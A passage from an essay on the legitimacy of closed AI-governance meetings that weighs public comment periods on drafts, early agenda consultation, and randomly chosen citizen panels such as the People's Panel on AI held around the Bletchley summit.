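
Outsiders saw only the finished texts from San Juan and Asilomar, and the Singapore organisers invited comments only after publishing theirs. Five weeks passed between the New Orleans meeting and publication, long enough to release a draft and ask for objections. The institute used part of that time for its poll, but there is no sign that the results changed the text.

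A comment period would let guests speak almost as candidly as they do now, because outsiders would see only the draft, not the conversation behind it. A union could have asked for a principle on collective bargaining, and a researcher in Nairobi could have asked, without travelling, for one on data labellers. For the comments to matter, the organisers would have to promise in advance to publish them, with a reason for each one they rejected.

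Inviting comments on a draft has its own bias. A large company can pay lawyers to write forty pages, while a gig worker may never hear about the draft. An organiser who excluded companies from the meeting could let them back in through the comments, perhaps with more influence than before. Organisers could guard against this by labelling each comment with the sender's interests, paying some affected groups for their time, and not counting comments as votes.

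Comments on a draft also come too late to satisfy the strictest version of the democratic argument, because someone has already chosen the subjects. The UN's Global Dialogue did better by taking written submissions while its agenda was still open. A private meeting could do the same on a smaller scale by asking the public for questions before sending invitations.

### Citizens chosen to represent the public

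The remaining remedy is to invite ordinary people, ideally chosen by lot so that neither the host nor an interest group picks them. In the Deccan Herald, Jeni Tennison describes a similar attempt around the Bletchley summit, a People's Panel on AI run through her organisation, Connected by Data. Its 11 members of the public, selected to be representative, attended events at the AI Fringe, a series held alongside the summit to widen the conversation. They discussed what they had seen, gave a verdict on AI and made recommendations.

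The panel was a useful idea, but its members were at the Fringe, not at the government's roundtables, so ministers and company heads did not have to answer them. Tennison doesn't claim that the panel's recommendations changed any decisions, but she thinks the chair's summary of the discussions showed the influence of the few civil society groups inside the summit. If she is right, those few groups had more influence than a representative panel outside it.

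A panel of 11 is also small. If 10% of the public hold some view and the organisers choose 11 people at random, there is a 31% chance that nobody on the panel will hold it. With 50 people the chance is about 0.5%. Organisers can balance a small panel by age, region or education, but they can't balance it on every opinion that may matter. Whoever runs the panel also decides what its members see and which experts they hear. Connected by Data had helped to coordinate the open letter against Bletchley, so a sceptic could ask whether a different convener would have got a different verdict.

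Critics call consultation without power "participation-washing", a term that the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues have applied to machine learning. The critics worry that an organisation gains legitimacy from people's involvement while giving them no control over the result. In Tennison's account of the New Delhi summit, for example, organisers added women to panels at the last minute as what she calls "a tokenistic nod to diversity", and brought in students to boost the numbers. Neither group had any say in what the summit was for.

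This objection applies to all the other remedies too. An organiser can invite three union members, publish their names, record their dissent and still do what he had planned. A simple test is to ask what the organiser would have had to do if the participants had said no. The People's Panel could have condemned the whole summit without obliging anyone to respond. Cambridge's review board for genetic engineering was in a much stronger position, because a public body backed it and it had laboratories in its own city to oversee.

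A private organiser can't give citizens that kind of legal power, but it can give them some of its own power over the meeting. A panel of about fifty people could meet first, with time and independent advice, and choose half the questions for the experts. Some of its members could then attend the closed sessions under the same confidentiality rule as everyone else. At the end, the panel could vote on whether the organiser may describe the result as a public consensus. If the panel refused, the organiser could still publish the text under the names of the people who wrote it.
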